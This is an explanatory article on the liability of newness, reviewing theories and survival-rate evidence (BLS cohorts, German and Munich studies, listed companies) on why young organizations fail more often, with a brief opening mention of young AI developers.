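# The liability of newness: why young organizations fail more often, and whether new AI developers are less safe

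## What is the liability of newness?

The liability of newness is the tendency of organizations to fail most often when they are new and less often as they age. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the phrase in 1965, in a chapter on how societies shape organizations. Later researchers looked for the pattern among labor unions, semiconductor makers, newspaper publishers and many other groups. The phrase refers to survival, and whether newness also affects safety is a more recent question. Several of the companies that train the most capable AI systems are only a few years old, and the weaknesses that make a young organization likely to close could also make it likely to cause harm.

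Schoonhoven (2025), in *liability of newness*, gives the example of an accountant who joins a company at its start. In a large, established company, several people with coordinated roles would share the accounting. At the new company, the accountant has to define all the tasks and do them, including getting figures from colleagues who may not know they need to provide any. To extend the example, suppose the colleagues met a few weeks ago, so the accountant cannot yet tell whose figures to trust, and no customer has bought twice, so nobody knows what a normal month of sales looks like. Even if all of these people did excellent work elsewhere, the company can run out of money while they learn to work together.

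### Stinchcombe's four reasons

Stinchcombe (2000), in *Social structure and organizations*, a reprint of the 1965 chapter, defined an organization as a set of stable social relations that people deliberately create to pursue specific goals continuously. An army and a political party fit this definition, but a family does not, because it serves many purposes at once, and neither does a committee that forms to run one candidate's campaign. The definition shows why being new is difficult, since founders are trying to build stable relations and have none on the first day. The argument about newness has four parts and takes up only three pages of the chapter, going by the page numbers that Ruef (2002) gives in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*.

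The members of a new organization have to learn their roles without predecessors to teach them. In an older organization, the person who holds a job can teach it to a successor, including the parts that nobody writes down, such as how to handle a standing conflict between two departments. Members of a new organization rely on general skills from earlier jobs, and learning the rest takes time.

In a new organization, people have to invent roles before anyone can learn them, along with the working relations and rewards around them. According to Schoonhoven, whoever creates a role must negotiate its scope with colleagues, which causes uncertainty, personal conflict and temporary inefficiency. An unfamiliar problem can also go unaddressed because it is in nobody's job description. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, describe the same difficulty in terms of routines,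 the repeated, learned patterns by which members of an organization get work done together, such as the steps nurses follow when handing over a shift. Routines save thought, keep practice consistent and make clear who does what, but a new organization has few of them. It also lacks a settled system for rewarding effective work, so its staff have to guess which efforts will be rewarded.

The members of a new organization are also mostly strangers to each other, and Stinchcombe wrote of "social relations among strangers". With no record to go on, a worker cannot know whether a colleague will finish a task on time and do it tolerably well. Loyalty to the employer is weak at first. Schoonhoven points out that a workplace full of strangers is more precarious in cultures where people place obligations to family and friends far above obligations to anyone else.

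A new organization also lacks stable ties with outsiders. An established company knows its suppliers and customers, and whom to call when something goes wrong. A new one has to find suppliers and customers, and often has to win them away from a competitor they already know. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, list failure to do this among the key factors that cause new organizations to fail. The stronger the ties between existing companies and their customers, the harder this is. New ventures also depend on authorities. Ruef observes that backers often move on to other opportunities when a venture fails to win official approval or secure its intellectual property.

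Founders can bring some of what a new organization lacks. Schoonhoven advises new companies to copy standard procedures for functions like accounting, to hire industry veterans and to include some managers who have worked together before. Yang and Aldrich make a similar case for founding teams with joint experience, because their members arrive with shared habits and know who knows what. A founding date is therefore only a rough measure of how new a company is in Stinchcombe's sense. Five engineers who leave an old firm together to start another bring routines and mutual trust, though perhaps no customers. But according to *Liability of Newness* (2025), an entry in an encyclopedia of business management, deliberately renewing resources and routines can substantially improve a venture's odds but cannot remove the threats altogether.

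### Why new kinds of organization suffer most

Stinchcombe expected the liability of newness to be greatest for new kinds of organization. Someone opening another restaurant can hire cooks who know the job and serve diners who know how to order, but the founders of the first organization of its kind have nobody to copy. *Social Structure & Organizations*, an overview of the 1965 chapter from the organization theory podcast Talking About Organizations, says the thesis centers on these new forms, which tend to fail unless people in and around them come to understand and share the new way of working. The forms that succeed often keep that way of working for a long time, even under competitive pressure.

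Gümüsay and Smets, in *Hybridity & Liability of Novelty*, call this extra burden the liability of novelty. Outsiders may not understand an unfamiliar kind of organization, or may understand it but not accept it, so its founders have more to prove than the founders of an ordinary new business.

Companies that set out to create new knowledge also face what Schoonhoven calls the liability of innovation. Nobody can predict with much confidence when the first working prototype will be ready or when sales will follow, so a science-based company may have to pay salaries for months longer than it planned, with no revenue to cover them. At the other extreme, Ruef points to trade and professional associations, which may work out of the offices of the organizations they represent and often raise few resources in their early years. Starting one disrupts very little, and its risk of disbanding may decline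 only modestly with age. The liability of newness is therefore likely to vary a good deal between populations of organizations, even if Stinchcombe was right to call it a general rule.

### Reliability, accountability and inertia

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman offered a second explanation in their paper *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*. They had started organizational ecology, a line of research that studies births and deaths in whole populations of organizations. While Stinchcombe had begun with the troubles of people inside a new organization, they began with selection, in which some organizations survive and others disappear, and with the traits that help the survivors.

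Their argument, as Singh and Lumsden summarize it, starts from the premise that selection in modern societies favors organizations that are reliable and accountable. A reliable organization delivers consistent quality, and an accountable one can rationally explain what it did and why. Both traits require a highly reproducible structure, in which roles, lines of authority and procedures stay the same from day to day, even if several people resign. A payroll office that pays everyone correctly only when one particular clerk is at work lacks such a structure.

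An organization's structure becomes more reproducible with age. Its members learn their tasks, coordinate with each other and train newcomers in its way of doing things. The public comes to regard it as legitimate, and its dealings with suppliers and customers become regular. This makes older organizations more reliable and accountable, so they fail less often.

A structure that members reproduce faithfully every day is also hard for them to change, so organizations grow more inert as they age. This was the paper's larger point. Hannan describes strong inertial pressure on the core features of organizations as a central premise of the field, which he and Freeman derived as a theorem in 1984. If established organizations rarely change at the core, a population changes mainly because some organizations die and others replace them. Ruef applies the same reasoning to older organizations that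 do try to change. Adopting a new goal may be especially dangerous for them, while modifying a product or service is less disruptive. An old organization can also stay the same while its environment changes, until its structure no longer fits. Researchers call the resulting rise in the risk of failure the liability of obsolescence.

The argument's first premise, that reliability and accountability help organizations survive, is probably its weakest. It clearly holds for a bank or an airline. But in a market where buyers and investors reward whoever first offers something new, a reproducible structure may help less and inertia may do more harm, which would shrink the advantage of age.

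In both explanations, age stands in for things that tend to change with it, such as skills and outside support, and is not itself a cause. Singh and Lumsden call for studies that measure those things directly. Ruef traces much of the early danger to the work of founding. Writing a business plan, for example, may reveal that the venture cannot cover its costs or that powerful interests oppose it. The venture may end at any such step, and the disruption gradually wears off once the founders have completed them. On this view, two organizations of the same age can face quite different risks, depending on how much of the founding work remains.

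### Survival rates and hazard rates

The survival rate is the share of an original group of organizations that still exists at a given age. The hazard rate is the chance that an organization still existing at that age will fail in the next period.

Suppose 100 firms open at the same time and 25 close within a year. The survival rate after one year is 75%, and the hazard rate for that year is 25%. If 15 more firms close in the second year, the survival rate drops to 60%. The hazard rate for the second year is 15 out of the 75 firms that were still open, or 20%. The table shows this invented cohort over four years, and another whose hazard rate stays at 20%. Numbers of firms are rounded.

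| Year | Falling hazard: open at start | Closures | Hazard rate | Constant hazard: open at start | Closures | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 25% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 75 | 15 | 20% | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| 3 | 60 | 9 | 15% | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| 4 | 51 | 5 | 10% | 51 | 10 | 20% |

A cohort's survival rate is the product of its yearly chances of survival. Over three years, that is 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.51 for the cohort with the falling hazard and 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.51 for the cohort with the constant hazard. Both have 51 firms left, but only the first shows a liability of newness. A statistic such as "about half of new firms close within three years" therefore does not distinguish them. A fall in yearly closures does not either, because closures fall in both cohorts as fewer firms remain.

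The liability of newness is the claim that an organization's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the coming year, falls as the organization ages. Researchers call any systematic relation between an organization's age and its hazard rate "age dependence", and a falling rate "negative age dependence".

### What counts as new, and what counts as failure

To compute a hazard rate, researchers have to decide when an organization's life begins. Singh and Lumsden report that most researchers measure age from when an organization begins to operate or formally incorporates, and leave out attempts that never get that far. Yang and Aldrich object that Stinchcombe's concern began earlier, with people still gathering resources and assessing competitors. Data from registers of firms miss some of the earliest failures, because some ventures collapse before their founders register them.

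It also matters whether a study counts establishments or firms. An establishment is a single place of business, such as a shop or factory. A firm is the company that owns one or more establishments, sometimes hundreds. When an old supermarket chain opens a branch, the branch is a new establishment but the chain is not a new firm. The parent company gives the branch manager job descriptions, a stock system, supplier contracts and probably a few experienced staff, so most of Stinchcombe's reasons apply only weakly. Establishment statistics that mix such branches with independent start-ups are therefore weaker evidence about newness than statistics on firms.

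A company may disappear from a register because it went bankrupt, because its owners closed it after paying every bill, or because a larger company bought it, so not every disappearance is a failure. A sale can be a rescue or the success the founders were working toward. A study that counts mergers and acquisitions as deaths will report a higher death rate than one that counts only closures, and the difference could be large in industries where big companies often buy small ones.

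Youth is hardest to distinguish from small size. The liability of smallness is the higher failure rate of small organizations, whatever their age. A small firm usually has thin reserves, and losing one customer may put it out of business. Most organizations start small and the survivors tend to grow, so a sample of young organizations consists largely of small ones, and an effect of size can be mistaken for an effect of age. Some early studies did not control for size at all. Schoonhoven recommends measuring size repeatedly over an organization's life, because its size in the first year is a poor predictor of its size in the tenth.

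Young organizations are not always small, and old ones are not always large. A family bakery that has traded for forty years is old but small, while a start-up that raises billions and hires a thousand people in its first year is young but large. By Stinchcombe's reasoning, the start-up's size offers limited protection, because its thousand employees are strangers who still have to learn their roles. Researchers have not fully settled how much of the early risk comes from age and how much from size. Yang and Aldrich note that many studies still found a link between age and failure after controlling for size, but Schoonhoven considers the question "far from being resolved".

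## How much more often do young organizations fail?

In the United States, a workplace that has just opened is about five times as likely to close within a year as one that has been open for twenty years. The counts behind this figure come from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, which tracks most private employers through their unemployment insurance reports. According to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a workplace's life begins in the first quarter in which it reports an employee. The bureau records a death once the workplace has reported no employees for four quarters in a row or has dropped out of the records. Deaths therefore exclude seasonal closures, such as a ski lodge shutting for the summer, but include profitable shops that close because their owners retire.

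The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) covers about 9.5 million establishments. In the first quarter of 2026, 323,000 new establishments opened, with an average of about three jobs each. In the second quarter of 2025, the latest quarter with data on permanent closures, 310,000 closed permanently.

### The hazard rate year by year

The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed the March 2013 cohort of establishments for ten years. After one year 79.6% were still open, a hazard rate of 20.4%. By March 2023, 34.7% were still open, so an average of about 9% of the remaining establishments closed each year after the first (0.796 × 0.912⁹ ≈ 0.347). If the first year's hazard rate had persisted, only about 10% of the cohort would have lasted the decade.

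The hazard rate kept falling after the second year, though unevenly. The table compares the 2013 cohort with an older cohort of 569,419 establishments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) gives yearly counts for the older cohort. The hazard rates are calculated from the agency's figures using the method in the previous section.

| Year of life | 2013 cohort: open at end of year | Hazard rate | 1994 cohort: open at end of year | Hazard rate |
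|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 20.4% | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 13.4% | 68.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 10.9% | 60.6% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 55.3% | 9.9% | 54.3% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 8.5% | 49.6% | 8.6% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 7.7% | 45.2% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 42.8% | 8.4% | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 39.9% | 6.8% | 38.3% | 7.6% |
| 9 | 37.6% | 5.8% | 35.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 7.7% | 33.6% | 5.9% |

The two cohorts started nineteen years apart, but their hazard rates rarely differ by more than a percentage point. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Entrepreneurship and the U.S. Economy* describes the same pattern in cohorts that started in other years.

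The 1994 cohort's hazard rate averaged 5.4% a year in years 11 to 15, 4.4% in years 16 to 20 and 4.0% in years 21 to 23. The main interruption to this decline came in the year to March 2009, during the Great Recession, when the rate rose from 5.2% to 6.3%. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) puts the share still open after three decades at around 13%. Since 18% were open after 23 years, the hazard rate in between must have averaged 4% or 5% a year. Most of the benefit of age therefore seems to come in the first 10 or 15 years, after which the hazard rate levels off well above zero.

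Survival rates for newer cohorts look similar so far. The *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Fairlie, 2026) gives a one-year survival rate of 77.9% for 2025, slightly below the 79.4% of 2019. Axios (2025) reported that 51.6% of the businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open five years later, despite the pandemic.

### What the official figures leave out

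The yearly tables probably understate how many establishments close in their first months. The agency counts each March, so the March 2013 cohort consists of establishments that opened in the previous twelve months and were still open that March. An establishment that opened in May 2012 and closed in January 2013 never appears. Knaup, in *Characteristics of Survival*, used quarterly data and found that 13% of the establishments that opened in the second quarter of 1998 had stopped operating within six months. If they had kept closing at that pace, about 24% would have closed within a year.

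A new branch of an old chain also counts as a birth in these tables. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005) followed only new firms with a single establishment. In leisure and hospitality, the sector that includes restaurants, 65% of these firms lasted two years and 44% lasted four, both only slightly below the average for all sectors. In the 2013 cohort, which includes branches, 55.3% of all establishments lasted four years. Some of that gap may exist because parent companies protect their branches, but some probably comes from quarterly counting, which catches more early closures. Fairlie notes that one-year survival rates for establishments and for firms have historically been very similar, so branches are unlikely to distort the first-year figure much.

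The American tables also omit businesses without employees. Statistics that cover a different set of businesses can give much lower survival rates. The Kansas Health Institute's *Entrepreneurship Upward Mobility Data Walk Poster* (2026), drawing on a 2023 book by Fairlie and others, reports that about half of American startups survive two years and only a third survive five. Statistics Norway's *Survival rate of newly established enterprises* reports that 54.5% of the enterprises founded in 2007 survived their first year and 29.8% survived five. The hazard rate was about 45% in the first year and 12% in the fifth. Very small enterprises probably account for much of the difference from the American tables. A claim like "half of new businesses fail within five years" therefore depends on how "business" is defined, although the hazard rate falls with age in the Norwegian data as well.

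Economic conditions affect failure rates less than age does. *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (Utah Department of Workforce Services, 2025) reports that 71.1% of the Utah establishments that started in 2008 survived their first year, compared with 77.6% of those from 2004 and 79.2% of those from 2017. Nationally, one-year survival was lowest in 2009, at 75.2%, according to Fairlie. The worst recession in decades raised the first-year failure rate by about four points, while the annual failure rate falls by more than twelve points over an establishment's first ten years.

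Failure rates differ more between industries. In the 2013 cohort, the first-year hazard rate was 12.5% in farming, forestry and fishing and 25.1% in information, a sector that includes publishers, broadcasters and software companies. Risk declined especially steeply in construction, which lost 24% of its new establishments in the first year but still had 40.1% open after ten, more than the average for all industries. In mining, quarrying, and oil and gas extraction, the hazard rate fell from about 21% in the first year to about 17% in the second. It then rose to about 23% in the third, which ran from March 2015 to March 2016, when oil prices were very low, so an industry-wide slump can evidently outweigh two years of learning.

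### Unions, chip makers and newspapers

None of these figures can show whether young organizations fail more often because they are new or because they are small. Members of the 1994 cohort had an average of 7.3 employees at the start, and the survivors had an average of 22.7 by 2017. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) reports that establishments less than a year old made up 11% of private establishments in the United States in March 2025 but employed 3% of the workers. Those that opened before March 1993 made up 14% of establishments and employed 38% of the workers.

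In their 1983 paper *The Liability of Newness*, John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan estimated how the death rate varied with age in three populations with little in common: national labor unions, semiconductor electronics manufacturers and newspaper publishers. They found a liability of newness in all three. Both small and large size carried risks, but the death rate still depended on age when the researchers controlled for size.

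The paper also distinguished between deaths by dissolution and deaths by merger, and the liability of newness differed between the two, as one would expect if they have different causes. A newspaper that folds in its first year probably ran out of money before it found enough readers. A rival that buys a newspaper is paying for its readers and advertisers, and a new newspaper has few of either. Combining the two kinds of death averages their age patterns, and the average may describe neither well.

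The best reason to take the result seriously is that it comes from three varied populations, and a union faces very different pressures from a chip maker. But we cannot tell from three populations how large the effect is across a whole economy.

### West German establishments

*Establishment exits in Germany* (Fackler, Schnabel and Wagner, 2012) uses data from 1975 to 2006 on a random half of all West German establishments with at least one employee covered by social security, and limits its analysis to the private sector.

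They checked where the workers went before counting an exit, because an establishment's number can also vanish from the records when a new owner takes over or the company reorganizes. If more than 80% of the staff reappeared together under another number, they did not count an exit. If less than 30% did, they assumed the establishment had really closed. They also counted the cases in between as exits, because they considered an establishment reorganized that much to be a different one. The check does not work for workplaces with one to three employees, where they may have counted too many closures.

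According to the paper's averages, about 13.2% of establishments up to five years old closed each year between 1985 and 2006, compared with about 5.6% of older ones. Young establishments were more than twice as likely to close, a gap of 7.7 percentage points. Among establishments of similar size in the same sector, with similar workforces and similar local unemployment, the gap was 5.1 points, roughly two-thirds as large.

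Size had a strong effect of its own. Establishments with one to three employees had an exit rate 9.4 points higher than those with 20 to 49, although the possible overcounting would inflate that number. For establishments with four to nine employees, the difference was only 2.0 points, well below the effect of being young. Having one to three employees raised the exit rate by 4.1 points more among young establishments than among older ones. Young establishments were also more sensitive to the local economy. Each additional point of regional unemployment raised their yearly exit rate by about 0.3 points, compared with less than 0.2 for older ones.

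Fackler and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in controlling for size. A firm in trouble often lays off staff a year or more before it closes, so its small size in the final year may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. The figures therefore separate the risk due to age from the risk due to size less exactly than they appear to.

Many earlier studies, including the one by Freeman, Carroll and Hannan, did not allow for risk falling at some ages and rising at others. Fackler and colleagues did, by estimating a separate effect for each year of age in the data for 2001 to 2006. An establishment in its first year was 12 percentage points more likely to close than one more than 25 years old. The difference fell to 6.4 points in the second year and 3.8 in the third, and it had disappeared by age six. (Yearly data cannot show whether the risk peaks some months into the first year.) The risk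 continued to fall until ages 15 to 18, when it was about 1.4 points below that of establishments more than 25 years old, and then slowly rose.

The failure rate rises again in old age, but only by about a ninth of its initial fall. Fackler and colleagues could not tell whether this rise comes from the liability of obsolescence or the liability of senescence, in which rules and routines pile up until they make an organization inefficient even in a stable environment.

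The American cohort of 1994 showed no such rise by its twenty-third year. One likely reason is that the American figures do not hold size constant. The surviving establishments had tripled their average workforce, and that growth may have offset any harm from aging. The German estimates remove this benefit by comparing old and young establishments of the same size, so the small, old establishments in the comparison are ones that have not grown.

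This choice of comparison has affected the whole field. Fackler and colleagues cite a 1998 review by Hannan and others of 18 studies that controlled for size as it changed over an organization's life. Only five found that risk fell steadily with age, while four found that it rose and then fell, and nine found that it increased. Some of the evidence for an increase comes from single industries, such as New York's credit unions and life insurers. The review seriously challenges the liability of newness as a universal law. It is a weaker challenge to the practical claim that young organizations close more often, because new organizations are usually smaller than old ones. But it does suggest that in some industries growth provides much of the protection that people attribute to age.

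### Companies on the stock market

The pattern can be absent among large companies. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found that the hazard rate was roughly the same at every age. A company that had been on the market for three years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been on it for thirty.

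A constant hazard rate produces the same kind of curve as radioactive decay. If λ is the hazard rate, the share of companies left after t years is e^(−λt), and half are gone after 0.693/λ years, whatever their age at the start. To estimate λ, Daepp and colleagues divided the number of deaths by the total years all the companies spent in the data. This gave 0.058 a year and a half-life of about 12 years. Two methods that do not assume a constant rate gave curves of nearly the same shape, with half-lives of 10.5 and 10.8 years.

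It was important to include companies that were still alive in 2009, even though their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out lowered the estimated half-life to about 7 years, because the remaining companies were the ones that had died early. Even with the surviving companies included, a constant hazard rate did not fit the data perfectly. More companies lived for a very long time than it would predict, and fewer disappeared in their first few years on the market.

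The result conflicts with the liability of newness less than it seems to, because of how the study measures age. Daepp and colleagues date a company's birth from the first year in which it reports sales in a database of listed companies. A company founded in 1990 that first sold shares to the public in 2000 would therefore enter the study in its eleventh year. By then it has trained its staff and found customers, and many of the weaker companies founded in 1990 have closed. The sale of shares has also just brought in money that can keep even a badly run company going for several years. In the American cohort of 1994, the hazard rate had fallen from 20.4% to 5.9% by the tenth year, and most of the decline was over. A study that began tracking companies at about that age would find a fairly constant hazard rate even if the liability of newness were severe.

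Mergers further complicate the comparison, because counting them as deaths can hide an effect of age. They made up 45.1% of the deaths in the study, while bankruptcy and liquidation together made up 8%. If a company's yearly risk of going bankrupt fell from 6% to 2% as it aged, and its chance of being bought rose from 2% to 6%, its total yearly risk of death would stay at 8%. Daepp and colleagues checked for this by separating mergers from all other deaths, and found a roughly constant rate for each. That makes the late starting point the more convincing explanation. The check is not conclusive, though, because the other deaths included many companies that left the stock exchange or disappeared for reasons not given in the database. The constant rate is therefore better evidence about how long companies stay on the stock market than about how often they fail.

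## Is the risk highest at founding or somewhat later?

Yearly figures show that the first year is the most dangerous, but not which part of it. A new shop might be most likely to close in its first month, before customers know about it, or in its tenth month, when the owner's savings run out. Stinchcombe's reasoning suggests the first month, because roles, routines and trust are weakest when an organization opens. In *Organizational Mortality*, Brüderl and Schüßler (1990) challenged this with data on German businesses. They found that the failure rate starts low, peaks some months or years after founding, and then falls, a pattern researchers now call the liability of adolescence.

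### Businesses in Munich

Brüderl and Schüßler studied businesses registered with Munich's chamber of commerce. The hazard rate peaked at 1.8% a month, according to Yang and Aldrich (2017). Their earlier paper, *Out of sight but not out of mind* (2012), gives a peak of 2.3% a month for simple tradesmen, whose businesses are usually very small.

Brüderl, Preisendörfer and Baumann (1991) surveyed founders in the same region for *Determinanten der Überlebenschancen neugegründeter Kleinbetriebe*. They started from nearly 30,000 business registrations made in Munich and Upper Bavaria in 1985 and 1986, drew a random sample of about 6,000, found current addresses for around 90% of them, and interviewed 1,849 founders in early 1990. Owners of closed businesses are hard to find, so many studies of start-ups include too many survivors. To avoid this, the researchers deliberately sampled more of the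 closed businesses. Of the founders they interviewed, 34% had already closed their businesses, about the same share as among all the registrations.

The risk of closing rose for the first nine to twelve months and then fell steadily. A 1992 analysis that Yang and Aldrich cite puts the hazard rate at about 0.75% a month at the start and 1.75% in the tenth month.

The yearly figures for the same businesses don't show this peak. After one year 14% had closed, and the total rose to 24%, 30%, 34% and 37% over the next four years. The yearly hazard rates are therefore about 14%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 5%, which looks like a simple liability of newness. The American tables in the previous section could hide a peak in the same way.

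### The log-logistic curve

Brüderl and colleagues described the rise and fall with a log-logistic curve. One way to write the hazard rate at age t is:

h(t) = b(λt)^(p−1) / (1 + (λt)^p)

Here p controls the shape of the curve, λ controls how quickly a business moves along it, and b controls its height. If p is greater than 1, the hazard rate rises until age (p−1)^(1/p)/λ and then declines. If p is 1 or less, it falls from the start. The same formula can therefore fit either a liability of adolescence or a liability of newness.

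Suppose p is 2, λ is 0.1 a month and b is 0.035, values chosen to resemble the Munich results. The hazard rate then rises from about 0.3% a month at one month to about 1.75% at ten months, and falls to about 0.8% at forty months and 0.6% at sixty months.

In the ordinary log-logistic curve, b must equal λ times p, which ties the height of the peak to its timing. With the numbers above, b would be 0.2 and the peak would be an unrealistic 10% a month. Brüderl and colleagues added a separate parameter for the height and let it vary with the characteristics of each founder and business. Changing the height does not move the peak, so their model assumes that the risk peaks at the same age for every business. The model can be used to show that businesses with more money close less often, but not to test whether their risk peaks later.

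Earlier researchers had mostly used curves that could not rise and then fall. In 1983 Glenn Carroll reanalyzed 52 sets of data on organizational deaths with three models, and most of the results supported a steadily falling death rate. One of the models assumes a constant rate, and in the other two, the Gompertz and Makeham models, the rate can only rise throughout or fall throughout. If the true rate rose for ten months and then fell for ten years, the best fit among the three would probably be a steady fall. Carroll's results are therefore good evidence that risk declines in the long run, but they provide little evidence about the first months.

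### The honeymoon

Fichman and Levinthal (1991) argued in *Honeymoons and the Liability of Adolescence* that a new business can be relatively safe at first because many relationships, including those between an organization and its backers, begin with a stock of assets. These can be money, trust, goodwill, psychological commitment or favorable beliefs about how things will turn out. They protect the relationship when early results are bad, and a larger stock protects it for longer. Fichman and Levinthal called the protected period a honeymoon.

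Money is the simplest case. A café that opens with €30,000 in savings and loses €3,000 a month can stay open for ten months. With €90,000, it could stay open for two and a half years at the same rate of loss.

A founder's initial beliefs can delay closure even when there is plenty of money left. Suppose a founder is initially 90% sure that the business can work, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a month of losses is twice as likely in a hopeless business as in a sound one. Each month of losses should then halve those odds. They would still be slightly better than even after three such months, but worse than even after four. For a founder who was initially only 60% sure, the odds would be worse than even after one. In the first week, neither founder has learned anything about the business, so they don't have much reason to quit then.

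As these endowments run out, more founders close their businesses and the hazard rate rises. It falls again once most of the failing businesses have closed and the others have begun to cover their costs or raised new money. New organizations may therefore be as disorganized as Stinchcombe thought and still survive for a while, because their endowments cover the cost of their mistakes.

Ruef points out that studies of the liability of adolescence have usually inferred the endowment from the pattern of failures instead of measuring it. A proper test would track how much founders bring, how fast they spend it and whether they can replace it. It would also have to rule out founding work itself as the cause. New ventures often take months or years to hire employees, win supporters and deliver a first product, and several such steps close together could produce a peak in failures regardless of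 money. One way to separate the explanations would be to compare ventures that launch their products at the same age but have different amounts of cash. If endowments matter most, the richer ones should fail later.

The evidence on endowments is mixed. Many of the Munich founders believed in starting as small as possible, with little money at risk, and building up step by step. Businesses started this way disappeared considerably faster. This fits the honeymoon argument, but it could also just reflect a liability of smallness. Wagner (1994) followed small firms that entered German manufacturing between 1979 and 1982 and found that their hazard rates tended to rise during the first few years before falling. A later peak makes sense if manufacturers need more starting capital and take longer to find out whether their products will sell. But Wagner found no clear link between a firm's starting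 size and its chance of survival, which is a problem for any account that treats initial resources as the main factor.

The timing probably varies by industry too. *Survival of Newly Founded Businesses*, a study of new establishments in low-, moderate- and high-tech industries, found that a log-logistic curve fit hazard rates fairly well in every industry it covered. Many narrowly defined industries had lower hazard rates than the broader groups that contained them, which the study interprets as a sign of a longer adolescence. That inference is shaky because a hazard rate can be low at every age without peaking later.

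### Ventures that fail before anyone records them

The main reply to Brüderl and Schüßler is that official registers miss ventures that collapse before registering, and that ventures can exist for a long time before they register. In the American panel that Yang and Aldrich used in both papers, ventures that registered with a government agency did so at an average age of 18 months. Those listed by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-reporting company, were on average 62 months old when they were listed.

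Ventures listed with Dun & Bradstreet were also less likely to fail. At any given age, their hazard rate was only 39% of that of unlisted ventures, and still only 47% after controlling for financial performance. Preisendörfer and Voss (1990), in *Organizational Mortality of Small Firms*, had already suspected a bias of this kind. Dun & Bradstreet collected its data to produce credit reports, so a business that failed before it could ask for credit would probably not be in the files.

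Even a survey that looks for founders directly can miss early failures. Left truncation occurs when researchers begin observing a venture only after it has already been at risk of failing. Ventures that started at the same time but failed sooner are missing from the data. Yang and Aldrich warn that an analysis that ignores this will overstate survival and can even show a liability of adolescence where none exists.

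Suppose the true hazard rate is 20% in a venture's first year, 15% in its second and 10% in its third. A survey enrolls 100 ventures on the day they start and another 100 one year after they start, then follows all of them. The survey cannot record any first-year failures in the second group, because a venture that had already failed could not have enrolled. A careless analyst would still count that group as at risk during its first year.

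| Year of life | Ventures under observation | Closures | Correct hazard rate | Ventures the careless analyst counts | Careless hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 200 | 10% |
| 2 | 180 | 27 | 15% | 180 | 15% |
| 3 | 153 | 15 | 10% | 153 | 10% |

An analyst who counts ventures as at risk before the survey first observed them will see the risk rise from 10% to 15% and then fall back, although it really fell every year. Counting each venture only from the age at which it was first observed corrects this error. The analyst must then know when the venture began, which a register does not usually record.

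Yang and Aldrich made this correction, and in their 2017 paper the hazard rate fell from the start. The result is less certain for the earliest months. In the sample for their 2012 paper, only a quarter of the ventures had begun within five months of the first interview, so the data cover few ventures at the youngest ages.

This objection may apply less to Munich than to the United States, because registration practices differ between countries. In Sweden, most founders deal with the authorities as their first step, so a Swedish register misses less than an American one. Munich may be closer to Sweden, because some people in the Munich sample had registered businesses that never began to operate. However, Brüderl and colleagues excluded these cases as outside their target group, and some of them may have been the early failures that Yang and Aldrich mean.

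The missing failures also cannot explain why the hazard rate in Munich rose for nine months or more after founding, because deaths before registration would only add to the risk at an earlier stage. Both findings could well be true. Many people give up while they are still exploring an idea and have little to lose. Those who go on to register have usually committed savings and told their friends, and they then enter a honeymoon period. On this view, the risk is high among people who are trying to start a business, drops when they open one, and climbs again as the money runs out.

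### Rising risk in old age

Researchers also disagree about whether organizations become more likely to fail in old age. Barron, West and Hannan found in 1994 that, controlling for size, New York credit unions (lenders owned by their members) became more likely to fail as they aged. The cause could be obsolescence, meaning a poor fit with a changed environment, or senescence, meaning internal decline, which can come from accumulated rules or from leaders who have held power too long.

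A credit union that serves the workers of one factory becomes obsolete if the factory shrinks and it cannot attract other members, however well its staff run it. If the factory thrives but each loan now needs the approval of four committees, the credit union is suffering from senescence. Ruef notes that in an environment that never changed, only senescence would raise the risk of failure. Real environments change, but few studies measure by how much. Ruef cites the credit union study in describing senescence, while Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, in *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, cite it as evidence of the pattern commonly called obsolescence.

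Le Mens and colleagues describe how an organization can become obsolete while getting better at its work. In their model, an offer's actual appeal equals its intrinsic appeal (how well it fits customers' tastes) multiplied by a fraction that grows as the organization learns to serve them. The organization gains or loses resources depending on its share of the total appeal in its market.

Suppose a restaurant's menu has an intrinsic appeal of 10. Its inexperienced staff realize half of that, so its actual appeal is 5. If its competitors have a combined appeal of 45, its share is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Fifteen years later the staff are excellent and realize 90% of the menu's appeal, but tastes have changed and the intrinsic appeal has dropped to 5. The actual appeal is now 4.5, and although the competitors are no stronger, the restaurant's share has fallen to about 9.1%. If it needs 9.5% to cover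 its costs, it has begun to use up its reserves.

Le Mens and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to data on American microbreweries and brewpubs and found that brewpubs become obsolete. Senescence has stronger support among American communes. *Paradise Lost?* (2009) examined communes between 1609 and 1965 and separated each commune's age from the age of its template, the design it followed. A commune founded in 1850 on a plan in use since 1800 is a new organization with an old template. If outdated designs were the problem, it should have been at greater risk than a commune founded the same year on a recent plan. The study found weaker evidence for this effect, and strong evidence that communes themselves decayed with age. It also found strong evidence that they matured, which lowers the risk, so learning and decay can both affect the same organization.

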